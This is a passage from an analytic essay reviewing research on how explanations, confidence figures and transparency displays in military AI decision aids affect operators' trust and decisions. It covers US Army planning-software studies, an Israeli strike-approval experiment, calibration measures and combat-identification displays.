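An army could measure advantage for its own planning software, but a 300-step plan would require 15,000 continuations. Frontier models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less text to check.

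Written reasoning still has some value. Du and colleagues cite evidence that it tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it, which fits the results on hard science questions. If the text contains a mistake, such as the wrong weight limit for a bridge, a planner has good reason to recheck the plan. But text without a visible mistake is weak evidence that the plan is sound.

### Should high-stakes systems be readable by design?

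In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and to use readable models instead. She argues that readable models can be about as accurate as black-box models if the data are well processed and the features meaningful, according to *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*. The paper also cites a comparison on predicting criminal reoffending that supports this.

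The fidelity example also supports Rudin's position. If a stand-in is as accurate as the original, the force could use it instead, but a much less accurate stand-in differs from the original in many of the cases it is supposed to explain.

Some critics think after-the-fact explanations do harm. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* reports that they call such explanations "fool's gold", rationalisations that discourage users from questioning the system. The explanations can also be biased themselves, which makes bias in the system harder to detect. Wood adds that an explanation helps only those who already trust it, and that a system that gives misleading explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none. Users might take the lack of an explanation as an honest sign that they have to judge for themselves.

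Rudin's argument, however, depends on having meaningful features. Data on reoffending can come as a table of entries that a reader understands, such as age and number of convictions, but a drone image comes as millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. Insisting on a readable model could also lead to deaths if it misses launchers that a network would have found.

An imperfect explanation can also be better than none. An overlay that highlights the mud exposes a real problem even if other overlays mislead, provided that nobody treats a sensible-looking one as proof. The article on medical AI defends after-the-fact explanations and notes that at least one complaint about them applies to all explanations. Despite these doubts, Wood accepts that careful use of explanations may reduce some of the worst risks of opaque systems.

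The choice between a readable system and an unreadable one depends on the inputs. A route planner works with distances, weight limits and fuel, which people already understand, so a force should use an unreadable planner only if it has tried a readable one and found it worse. For images, designers could combine the two by having networks detect parts such as barrels and tracks and a short scoring system turn those parts into a label. Nobody could read how the network found a barrel, but the operator could check the picture for one.

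## Does showing how a system works make people trust it more?

Showing people how a system works sometimes raises their trust in it. In US Army experiments on planning software, operators usually made better decisions when they could see the reasons for the software's advice. In one of these experiments, operators had the least trust in the display that best protected them from wrong advice. In a larger experiment, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human officers, and more detail reduced the difference. Researchers need to know when the advice was right to tell whether such changes are improvements.

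### When more trust helps and when it does harm

Suppose the sergeant's classifier labels 100 vehicles, 80 of them correctly, and he follows 70 of the labels. A designer then adds one of two versions of an explanation to his screen. With either version, he follows 80 labels.

| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right labels | 60 before, 72 with version A, 62 with version B | 20 before, 8 with version A, 18 with version B |
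| 20 wrong labels | 10 before, 8 with version A, 18 with version B | 10 before, 12 with version A, 2 with version B |

The sergeant decides well when he follows a right label or rejects a wrong one, which he did 70 times before the change. That number rises to 84 with version A, because the explanation helps him tell right labels from wrong ones, but falls to 64 with version B, because the explanation mostly makes wrong labels look convincing. A researcher who measured only his trust, or only how many labels he followed, might report the same success for both.

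An explanation could also raise his trust evenly, so that he accepts a third of the labels he used to reject, whether they are right or wrong. He would then follow about 6.7 more right labels and 3.3 more wrong ones. If acting on a right label brings a benefit of B and acting on a wrong one does harm of C, the change is worth 6.7B − 3.3C, which is positive only when C is less than twice B. An even rise in trust can therefore help in drone defence but do harm in strikes near civilians, even with the same operator and classifier.

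### Reasons for a plan

The clearest evidence that an explanation can work like version A comes from the first study for IMPACT, a US military project to help one operator direct several unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants played that operator. For each mission, the software recommended a main plan and a backup. In three of the eight missions, the main plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Before each mission, participants received four messages, two of which mattered.

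Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the basic plan. Another added the reasons for the plan, using a text box and a wheel whose wedges stood for considerations such as speed and sensor coverage. The fullest display also showed uncertainty by fading wedges and vehicle icons and adding statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

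*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, reports how often participants accepted right plans and rejected wrong ones. The last two columns below follow from those rates and the ratio of five right plans to three wrong ones.

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | All plans accepted | Good decisions |
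|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

Participants accepted about the same share of plans with every display, but they were much better at choosing which plans to accept when the display included explanations. Acceptance rates alone would not have shown this effect. When participants saw only the plan, they did little better than if they had accepted every plan, which would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

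The effect on reported trust is less clear. Participants rated their trust in different stages of the software's work using a version of a standard questionnaire, with items such as whether the system is deceptive. Their trust in how it analysed information did not differ between displays. Their trust in its recommendations was higher with the fullest display than with the plan alone, but trust with the display that gave reasons without uncertainty did not differ significantly from either. The study's abstract somewhat overstates these results by describing trust as increasing with the level of transparency.

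The study shows that seeing the software's reasons and uncertainty together raises trust, but not that seeing the reasons alone does, because the fullest display included uncertainty. The results for participants' decisions are easier to interpret. Adding the reasons alone made participants better at both accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones, and adding uncertainty information then helped almost entirely with rejection. A later IMPACT study separated uncertainty from the software's forecasts.

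Transparency did not slow participants down or increase their workload. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses.

Two features of the experiment made it easy for explanations to help. The supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. In real use, an explanation may misrepresent how the system reached its answer, and an overlay that wrongly highlights a gun barrel could persuade an operator to accept a bad label. People in the experiment could also catch the errors by comparing the software's reasons with what they had learned elsewhere. If the software favours a boat because it is the fastest, and the commander has just said that speed doesn't matter, the operator can spot the mistake. When a classifier mistakes mud for armour,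 the operator has no such message to check it against.

### A robot for an infantry squad

Army researchers also tested displays for the Autonomous Squad Member, the robot that carries supplies for infantry. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues randomly divided 45 college students into three groups of 15. After about 45 minutes of training, each student watched a simulated robot follow a set path through six scenarios and answered questions about what it was doing.

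All three groups saw coloured icons showing the state of the robot's battery, perception, mechanical parts and communications. One group saw only these. Another also saw zones on the map where shelling, jamming or rough ground threatened the robot, or where conditions favoured it. The third saw the icons and zones, plus a forecast of the robot's state at the end of the route and an indication of which zones were uncertain. Students rated their trust on eleven items, each from 1 to 7, before and after watching the robot.

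| Display | Average trust before | Average trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Status only | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Status and zones | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Status, zones, forecast and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 |

Trust rose only among students who saw the zones without the forecast. Chance alone would produce differences this large between the groups slightly less than one time in twenty, and no two groups differed significantly from each other. On a second questionnaire, students estimated what percentage of the time the robot would act as it should. The display made no clear difference to their answers or to their workload, which averaged 38, 37 and 41 for the three groups on a scale from 0 to 100.

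On a third questionnaire, the status-only group reported the least trust at every stage of the robot's work. But students filled in that questionnaire only at the end, and the status-only group seems to have been less trusting from the start. When students first answered the percentage questionnaire, after seeing only a picture of the robot, that group averaged 66, while the other two averaged 75 and 74. With only 15 students in each group, a few sceptics can produce a gap like that.

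The students who saw the zones may also have simply liked having a more useful map. Boyce and colleagues describe the zones as reasoning information, but a red patch for shelling describes the ground rather than how the robot chose its route. And because the students had no advice to accept or reject, their answers can't show whether any extra trust was deserved.

Selkowitz and others ran a further study of the same robot, published in 2016, which Bhaskara reviews. They compared four displays, the first showing only the robot's status and the others adding its reasons, then its predicted outcomes, and finally its uncertainty. Participants reported more trust when the display included reasons and predicted outcomes than when it showed only status, or status and reasons. When it also included uncertainty, trust did not differ significantly from that of any other group. Workload again stayed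 the same.

Reasons alone did not raise trust in this study, whereas in the earlier one only the information closest to reasons did. The earlier study added forecasts and uncertainty together, so the two results could be compatible if uncertainty tends to cancel the effect of a forecast. They could also just reflect small samples. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, cover two studies of Army displays and conclude that transparency raised trust "only to a degree", with no further rise once designers added information about uncertainty.

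The Selkowitz study did find that showing people a robot's predicted outcomes helped them understand it. At intervals, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants about the robot's status, its reasons and what would happen next. Those who saw predicted outcomes answered questions about its reasons and the future better than those who saw only its status and reasons. An operator who knows why a robot has slowed down can better decide whether to intervene, regardless of how much he says he trusts it.

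### When more detail made operators careless

In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (2016), Julia Wright studied complacency, the tendency to accept a system's advice without checking it. Participants supervised a three-vehicle convoy moving through a simulated town. Software called RoboLeader sometimes suggested a change of route, which they accepted or rejected. They also had to answer messages from headquarters and watch for threats, so they had good reason to want the software to handle the route.

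Wright randomly assigned participants to different versions of RoboLeader's messages. The shortest message only recommended a change of path. A longer one gave the reason, for instance "Activity in area: Dense Fog". The longest also gave the time of the report, such as one hour ago.

In the first experiment, participants had map information about their current route but none about the alternative. Those who saw the reason for the recommendation accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the recommendation. But participants who saw the time of the report as well as the reason accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the reason without the time, and they did not do significantly better than those who saw only the recommendation. According to Bhaskara, none of the messages changed how often people rejected correct suggestions.

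This is surprising, because the age of a report is useful information. But Wright's participants had no obvious way to tell how much an hour mattered, since fog might or might not lift in that time. Wright describes the added detail as ambiguous and notes that other studies have linked ambiguity to complacency. A busy person who can't work out what a detail means may let the software decide. If so, designers should show what a detail implies for the decision, for example that fog in this valley usually clears within an hour.

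Fewer errors got through when participants saw the reason without the time than with either of the other messages, but this group trusted the software least. Trust was highest among those who saw both. The difference in trust between these two groups was significant, although the overall difference among the three was not. People also rated the software as least usable when it gave the reason alone. One possible explanation is that seeing a reason prompts people to check it, which is tiring and sometimes uncovers a mistake. An army that chose its displays by operator preference would therefore have picked one that let more errors through.

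In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Seeing the reason for a suggestion now had little effect on complacency, presumably because they could judge the suggestion themselves. They rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions than participants in the first experiment, whichever message they received. Adding the time of the report again seemed to make people more complacent, and they decided faster. Wright concludes that giving operators more information about their surroundings can offset some of the harm from a badly chosen level of explanation.

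This suggests that designers could put more effort into giving operators an independent source, such as a second sensor. Operators could then check the software's answer even if no one can explain how the software reached it. An image classifier's explanations are hard to verify, so a second camera angle may help more than a coloured overlay. The second camera will not help if both cameras feed the same faulty classifier and the operator never looks at the pictures.

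### Why the results vary

Designers expect a transparent display to give the operator an accurate mental picture of the system, which should lead the operator to trust the system in proportion to its merits and therefore follow the right advice. Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including the first IMPACT study, the Selkowitz study and Wright's work on convoys, and found that researchers had mostly measured the end of this chain. According to the review, only the Selkowitz study tested how well people understood the situation, and none tested whether they had an accurate picture of the system itself.

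The results suggest that showing a system's reasons may improve decisions even if it doesn't increase trust. In the IMPACT study, reasons improved decisions without significantly raising trust. In Wright's first experiment, they led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations, while trust, if anything, fell. The convoy commander with orders to keep radio silence could correct the software's plan without judging how trustworthy the software was in general.

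A good explanation might lower trust. A person who has never seen a system's reasons may assume they are sensible. Once she can see them, she will find some that are not. If she trusted the system too much to begin with, the drop in trust is an improvement, but on a questionnaire it will look as if the display failed.

Bhaskara finds that giving reasons generally improved performance, but adding further information did not do so reliably. In another experiment by Wright and others, published in 2015, participants guided a team of soldiers and a robot between checkpoints with limited fuel. They used less fuel when the display included reasons for each route than when it showed only coloured routes. When researchers added a forecast of how each choice would affect the whole mission, participants used more fuel than with the reasons alone. They also spent longer at each checkpoint with either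 of the fuller displays than with the basic one.

Three of the studies in the review measured speed, and this was the only one to find a delay. Three measured workload, and none found that transparency increased it. These results may be too optimistic for a headquarters at war. Bhaskara points out that nobody had tested whether time pressure or extra work would change the effect of transparency. A display that slows an operator by five seconds matters little in a laboratory, but it would take up a quarter of the time the sergeant had for each label.

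The studies also disagree partly because researchers used the same words for different things. For one team, the highest level of transparency meant providing a forecast, for another it meant stating uncertainty, and for Wright it meant giving the age of a report. Averaging their results would mix the effects of three different kinds of information, so it would not give a meaningful estimate of the effect of "high transparency."

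### Israeli personnel and the decision to strike

Unlike these experiments, the two in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a Journal of Conflict Resolution paper by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, asked people to approve an attack. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision support system for targeting, according to the abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026) by the security expert Bruce Schneier. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains that they wanted to know whether people would defer to intelligence from AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because they doubted the machine and worried about who would answer for its errors.

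Participants judged possible strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human intelligence officers. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from the officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He argues that legal and ethical scholars have often assumed that people will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny, and have repeated this so much that it could become conventional wisdom without anyone testing it.

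The result is valuable because it comes from many military personnel using a realistic interface. It is consistent with the West Point experiment, in which cadets seldom followed wrong advice from an algorithm, and is evidence against the view that military personnel will accept any recommendation from a machine.

Shereshevsky and his colleagues call the reluctance they found algorithmic aversion, but participants were right to prefer the officers' intelligence if it really was more reliable than the system's. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account gives separate approval rates for right and wrong recommendations, which are needed to fill in the two-by-two table.

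It could even be reasonable for aversion to the system to grow with expected harm. Suppose a participant thinks that human officers are right about 95 per cent of the time and the system about 90 per cent. By the threshold C/(B + C), a strike whose failure would do four times as much harm as its success would do good requires an 80 per cent probability of success, so he approves it on either recommendation. If the harm is twelve times the benefit, the threshold is about 92 per cent, which falls between the two accuracy rates, so he approves the strike only if the officers recommend it, even though his opinion of the system is unchanged. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 99 per cent, and he again treats the two recommendations alike, approving the strike on neither.

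The comparison with human officers also can't rule out automation bias. If participants approved 60 of 100 plainly faulty strike recommendations when they came from officers and 50 when they came from the system, they would have trusted the system less than the officers but still approved half of its faulty strikes. The finding is evidence against the narrower fear that people defer to software more than to a colleague.

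### What the explanations did

Explanations made participants less averse to the system and, according to the abstract, promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups, but a gap too small to detect may still exist.

One reader, who summarised the paper in a comment below Schneier's post, described the explanations as three points of source data attached to each strike scenario. Explanations of this kind disclose data rather than how an algorithm reached its answer, although the term "explainable AI" may suggest otherwise. Source data is easier to provide truthfully than a coloured overlay, because the system only has to show which records it used, and an analyst can check a record against its source.

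According to the same reader, the second experiment included the explanatory data and the first did not. If so, the effect of explanations was estimated by comparing the two experiments, and other differences between them, such as who took part, could account for some of it. A single experiment that randomly gave the explanation to half the participants would be stronger evidence.

A gap between two groups can also close in more than one way. Suppose participants without explanations approved 70 of 100 strikes based on the officers' intelligence and 55 of 100 based on the system's. With explanations, approvals for the system might rise to 70, or approvals for the officers might fall to 55 because the extra detail exposed weaknesses that participants had overlooked when they relied on a colleague's word. Both outcomes would eliminate the gap, but participants would approve 15 more strikes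 in every 100 in the first case than in the second.

It is also possible that participants did not come to trust the system more. A person who sees only a recommendation has to judge it by its source. Once she can read the intercepted message and look at the photograph, the source matters less, and she will tend to give similar answers whether a person or a machine assembled the evidence. If so, explanations partly replaced trust. That would be better than a general rise in confidence, because her decision would depend on the evidence for each strike.

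But it would be better only if the evidence on the screen were a fair sample. Clive Robinson, another commenter on Schneier's post, objected that an analyst who can see some of the inputs can't tell whether he is seeing all of them. A system might show three records that place a fighter in a building and omit a fourth that places him in another town. Every record shown would be accurate, but an analyst who read them carefully would be more confident in a wrong answer than one who had seen no explanation.

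According to the first commenter, men, conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes. Approval rates therefore partly reflect how willing participants were to strike, whatever they thought of the system. Comparing groups that differ only in the source of their intelligence can still isolate the effect of the source. But it would be wrong to treat a high approval rate as a sign of high trust in AI, or to judge an explanation successful because approvals rose.

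A further experiment could settle most of this by including recommendations that the researchers know contain errors a careful reader could find. Some participants would see no explanation, some an accurate one, and some a misleading one that left out a contrary record. If accurate explanations raised approval of sound strikes and lowered approval of faulty ones, they would work like version A of the sergeant's display. If misleading explanations raised approval of faulty strikes as much as accurate ones raised approval of sound strikes, a force would need to check the quality of its explanations before using them.

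The conditions of use would still differ from those of an experiment. Another commenter quoted a passage from the paper citing reports that operators in Gaza approved some of Lavender's targets in as little as 20 seconds because they had come to trust it so much. This seems to contradict the aversion that the researchers found, and the commenter wondered whether participants had behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. Both accounts could be accurate, since a person with only one scenario to consider has time to doubt the machine and read three pieces of source data. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations, and wants researchers to find out which conditions make people rely on AI more or less.

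## What does showing the system's uncertainty do to trust and to decisions?

Source data helps an analyst check a recommendation, but not decide which recommendations to check when there isn't time to check them all. Showing a confidence level with each answer can help with that decision. In experiments, showing uncertainty has often improved people's decisions without raising their trust. It helps only if the confidence level is lower when the system is more likely to be wrong, and if people become more careful in those cases rather than in all of them.

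### Where stated confidence comes from

An image classifier computes a score for each label it can give, then converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1. The usual conversion, called softmax, is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_i is the score for label i. If a vehicle scores 3 for "hostile", 1 for "friendly" and 0 for "neutral", the stated confidence in "hostile" is 0.84. Training adjusts the classifier so that the right labels get high numbers on the training pictures. Nothing in the formula guarantees that labels at 0.84 will be right 84 times in 100 on a battlefield.

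*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three main ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. Engineers can use the probabilities the model computed for each word as it wrote, ask the model to state a percentage, or ask it the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree.

None of these is quite the probability that the answer is true. If a model could equally well have written "depot" or "warehouse", the word it wrote gets a low probability even though both words describe the same building. A percentage the model gives on request is text produced in the same way as the answer. A model can also give the same wrong answer ten times in a row.

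### Noisy data and unfamiliar situations

A system may be uncertain because its data are noisy. Even the best possible classifier would sometimes confuse a fuel truck with a launcher seen through dust at dusk. A system may also be uncertain because what it sees is unlike anything in its training, such as a new type of launcher, even in perfect light. Statisticians call uncertainty from noise "aleatoric" and uncertainty from lack of knowledge "epistemic".

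The operator's response should depend on why the system is uncertain. If the picture is noisy, he can send the drone closer. If the launcher is a new type, a sharper picture will not help the classifier, and someone who has read last week's intelligence report should make the decision.

A single softmax figure does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and may not reveal unfamiliarity at all. A classifier with three labels has to divide its confidence among them even when the object fits none of them, so a combine harvester may score high for "hostile". The US Air Force algorithm that was right about 25 per cent of the time in 2021 still gave 90 per cent confidence. Engineers can look for unfamiliar cases by training several classifiers and seeing where they disagree, but the classifiers may all make the same mistake about an object that none was trained on.

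*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists four problems that a system for identifying targets has to handle: imprecise evidence, uncertainty about which of several nearby objects the evidence belongs to, conflicting sources, and objects whose true identity is not on the system's list. This kind of belief model can assign weight to "hostile or neutral" without splitting it between the two, so an operator can tell evenly balanced evidence from almost no evidence. Softmax might give 0.5 for each label in both cases.

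### Measuring calibration

To measure how far a system's stated confidence is from matching how often it is right, testers sort its answers into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that are right, and conf_b is their average stated confidence. An invented test of 100 labels shows how it works:

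| Bin | Labels | Average stated confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Below 0.7 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The expected calibration error is 0.075. This classifier is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the bottom one. Comparing its average confidence (0.825) with its overall accuracy (0.79) would make it look better calibrated, because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel out.

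The average calibration error can be low even when the classifier is seriously overconfident in its highest-confidence bin, which matters most for lethal decisions. In that bin, it makes 10 errors per 100 predictions, twice the 5 its confidence implies.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence is informative. A classifier that gives every label 0.9 and is right 90 per cent of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the operator find the wrong labels. An overconfident system can still be useful if its more confident answers are more often right, because a force with good records can work out how accurate the system is at each confidence level. Engineers can reduce overconfidence by dividing the scores by a constant before the softmax step. Dividing the scores in the earlier example by 2 lowers the confidence in "hostile" from 0.84 to 0.63. Engineers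 choose the constant using test data, so it may be wrong for new conditions.

### When disclosure improves decisions

Suppose an aid labels 100 vehicles. It marks 80 labels as high-confidence, of which 78 are right, and 20 as low-confidence, of which 12 are right. The operator alone would be right 75 per cent of the time in both groups.

| What the operator does | Right among the 80 | Right among the 20 | Total right |
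|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Always follows the aid | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Follows only high-confidence labels | 78 | 15 | 93 |
| Overrides the low-confidence labels and half of the high-confidence ones | 69 | 15 | 84 |

If he uses his own judgment only for the low-confidence labels, he gets three more right than if he follows the aid every time. In the last row, seeing the aid's uncertainty makes him doubt it so much that he also uses his own judgment for 40 of the high-confidence labels. He gets 30 of those right, while the aid would have got 39. He would have done better if he had not seen the confidence marks and had followed every label. The benefit of the marks disappears once he uses his own judgment for more than 13 of the 80 high-confidence labels.

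Selective use also fails if the confidence labels are uninformative. If the aid were right 90 per cent of the time in both groups, following it only when its confidence was high would give 87 right answers, three fewer than always following it. The operator also has to be more accurate than the aid on the low-confidence cases. These may well be difficult for him too, and if he got only 55 per cent of them right, selective use would give 89 right answers.

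### The second IMPACT study

The first IMPACT study of planning software for unmanned vehicles added uncertainty and forecasts together. Kimberly Stowers and others separated them in a second study, which *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* summarises. College students again chose between a recommended plan and a backup. One display gave the software's reasons, a second added forecasts, and a third showed uncertainty as well.

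Students made the best decisions with the display that showed the most information. Their workload did not increase with more information, but they took significantly longer to respond, which had not happened in the first study.

The researchers had also redesigned how the display showed uncertainty. Cha and colleagues describe a chart that compared the plans on time, coverage, fuel and general capability, with hollow circles marking uncertain estimates. Yellow text beside the chart explained which information was uncertain and which assumptions the software used in its place. Cha and colleagues conclude that marking an outcome as uncertain is useful even without a number, especially if the display can give the reason, such as unknown road conditions near the east gate.

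The reason probably helped because, as in the first study, students had reports that the software lacked. If they had seen only "70 per cent", they would not have known which report to compare with the plan.

The effect on trust was weaker. Chen and colleagues report that students trusted the software's ability to analyse information more with the fuller displays, but adding uncertainty did not raise that trust further. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty may reduce trust and make a system less usable. Better decisions matter more than higher trust, but a display will not improve decisions if operators dislike it enough to switch it off.

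Showing uncertainty did not help in every task. In the study of the robot that carries supplies for infantry, adding uncertainty information to forecasts did not improve participants' understanding of the robot any further. Participants were monitoring the robot and did not have to accept or reject a plan, so they had less use for the information.

### Telling soldiers how often an aid is right

A simpler approach is to tell users how reliable each kind of answer has been. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a report for Canada's defence research agency, describes how researchers tested this with a simulated device for telling friends from enemies. In the real version, a unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the result is "unknown", and the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend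 whose transponder has failed.

How a soldier should treat an "unknown" depends partly on what share of unknowns are enemies. Suppose shooting a friend does three times as much harm (C) as shooting an enemy does good (B). Firing then does more good than harm on average only if the chance that the target is an enemy is above C/(B + C), or 75 per cent. A soldier with no other evidence should therefore fire if 80 per cent of unknowns are enemies, but not if 67 per cent are.

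In an experiment published in 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands told half of their participants how often a device's "unknown" response meant an enemy. The other participants struggled to estimate the device's reliability themselves. According to Bryant, those who were told the true figure trusted the device and relied on it appropriately.

The researchers measured reliance on the device unusually well. They recorded how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends, and used the two rates to separate the ability to tell enemies from friends from general readiness to fire. They then calculated the best level of readiness given the share of enemies in the task and the payoffs for right and wrong decisions. Participants relied too much or too little on the device if their readiness differed from that level.

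In another experiment, the researchers made the simulated device more like real prototypes by changing how it was activated and how it gave its answer. These changes affected participants' trust in the device but generally not their reliance on it.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared ways of displaying the reliability figure. They showed it as either a pie chart or a mesh that became more degraded as reliability fell, and placed it either together with the friend-or-unknown signal or elsewhere on the screen. Participants told friends from enemies better when they saw the mesh rather than the pie chart, and relied on the device more appropriately when reliability and the signal appeared together. A soldier who has to look in two places may act on the signal before seeing how reliable it is.

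Participants in these experiments learned the system's performance record for one kind of answer, "unknown". The record was the same for every "unknown", so it could help them decide how cautious to be but not which unknown was a friend. It would also mislead them if the share of enemies changed, for example if they moved from open desert to a town full of civilians.

### How good is a language model's stated confidence?

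*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used trivia tournaments between teams of people and AI agents to test stated confidence. The tournaments included 23 experienced human players and 16 agents running on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For some questions, each team first gave its own answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence and explanations, and then made a final choice.

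When the people and the agents disagreed, choosing between their answers based on the agents' stated confidence did about as well as chance, even though disagreements are when a team needs that figure. In one case, an agent was 93 per cent confident in the wrong chemical element, while its teammate was 87 per cent confident in the right one. Another agent interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence, but the correct answer was Christ.

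The agents' track records were more useful. In another part of the game, agents could answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Teams could silence an agent, and its recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether they did. Eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing agents than they would have by leaving them on, and gained 79 per cent of what they would have gained with perfect foresight.

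The question writers tried to make the questions hard for AI, so the agents' confidence may be more informative on ordinary questions. But an enemy also tries to create hard cases, which makes this a fairer test for war than for ordinary use. The models were old by late 2026, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models are calibrated.

The level of detail in which uncertainty is shown matters, as well as the accuracy of the figures. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, along with answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the argument, or shading that marked uncertain words. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web.

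People who saw uncertainty shaded word by word agreed with the model 73 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who saw no uncertainty. Those who saw an uncertainty figure for each step did not agree more often, but they checked less. They clicked links on 32 per cent of questions rather than 56 per cent, and searched the web on 25 rather than 34 per cent. Accuracy ranged from 62 to 66 per cent, with no significant difference between the groups.

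Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But participants' accuracy did not improve, and the figures came from the model whose answer they were judging. A staff officer who sees a confidence figure beside each line of an intelligence summary might similarly stop opening the original reports. The study can't establish that detail alone caused these effects, because the displays also differed in design and in the method used to calculate uncertainty. The researchers defend this as realistic, since each level of detail calls for its own method.

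### Do officers misread probabilities?

One objection to all such displays is that people under stress will misunderstand them. *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a War on the Rocks article by the military pilot Daniel Eichler and the data engineer Ronald Thompson, imagines a drone warning a soldier that three men ahead are 59 per cent likely to be hostile. One soldier might treat this as a coin toss and another as near certainty. Eichler and Thompson compare this with the 2016 US presidential election, when many people took a 30 per cent chance of a Trump victory to mean he could not win. They fear that soldiers will either obey such software or stop trusting it the first time an unlikely outcome occurs.

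The difference between 50 and 59 per cent seldom matters to the decision to strike. At 59 per cent, a strike is worth making only if a wrong one does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. The dangerous mistake is to read 59 per cent as near certainty, because a soldier who reads it as a coin toss should look again, as should one who reads it correctly.

Misjudging probabilities is more worrying near the top of the scale. Cha and colleagues cite research showing that people give too little weight to changes at the extremes. Going from 50 to 55 per cent barely changes the odds, from 1:1 to about 1.2:1. Going from 95 to 99 per cent raises them from 19:1 to 99:1 and cuts the number of errors by four-fifths. A strike that could kill civilians requires a probability in this range, so people are likely to misjudge the differences that matter most.

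Designers can also choose a misleading figure. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested 60 university students who had to keep simulated drones steady while looking for threats in their pictures, with help from an automatic detector. In 50 trials, the less reliable of two detectors caught 13 threats, missed 2, raised 11 false alarms and correctly stayed silent 24 times. All of these descriptions of it are true:

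| Description | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of all its responses that were right | 74% |
| Share of threats it caught | 87% |
| Share of safe scenes in which it stayed silent | 69% |
| Share of its alarms that were real | 54% |
| Share of its silences that were right | 92% |

Each student received either the overall figure, the two figures for threats and safe scenes, or the two for alarms and silences. Students given the figures for threats and safe scenes did worst on the two tasks combined. With this detector they averaged 9.9 points out of 15 per trial, compared with 10.6 for those given the overall figure and 11.0 for those given the figures for alarms and silences. A student cannot work out from the 87 and 69 per cent figures how often alarms are real unless she also knows how common threats are.

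The groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the detectors or in how accurately they found threats. The gain came from how students used their attention. When the less reliable detector was silent, students who knew that 92 per cent of its silences were correct left the pictures unchecked 84 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the threats-and-scenes group. Checking less gave the students who knew this figure more time to steady the drones, which was worthwhile in this game. But if a missed threat could kill a platoon, students might have been right to check every picture.

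The experiment also shows a risk in relying on training. Before it began, the researchers had every student calculate their group's kind of figure from an example, and repeated the explanation until the student got it right. The threats-and-scenes group still did worst, so a short lesson did not make up for a badly chosen number. Soldiers would also have to remember the lesson under fire.

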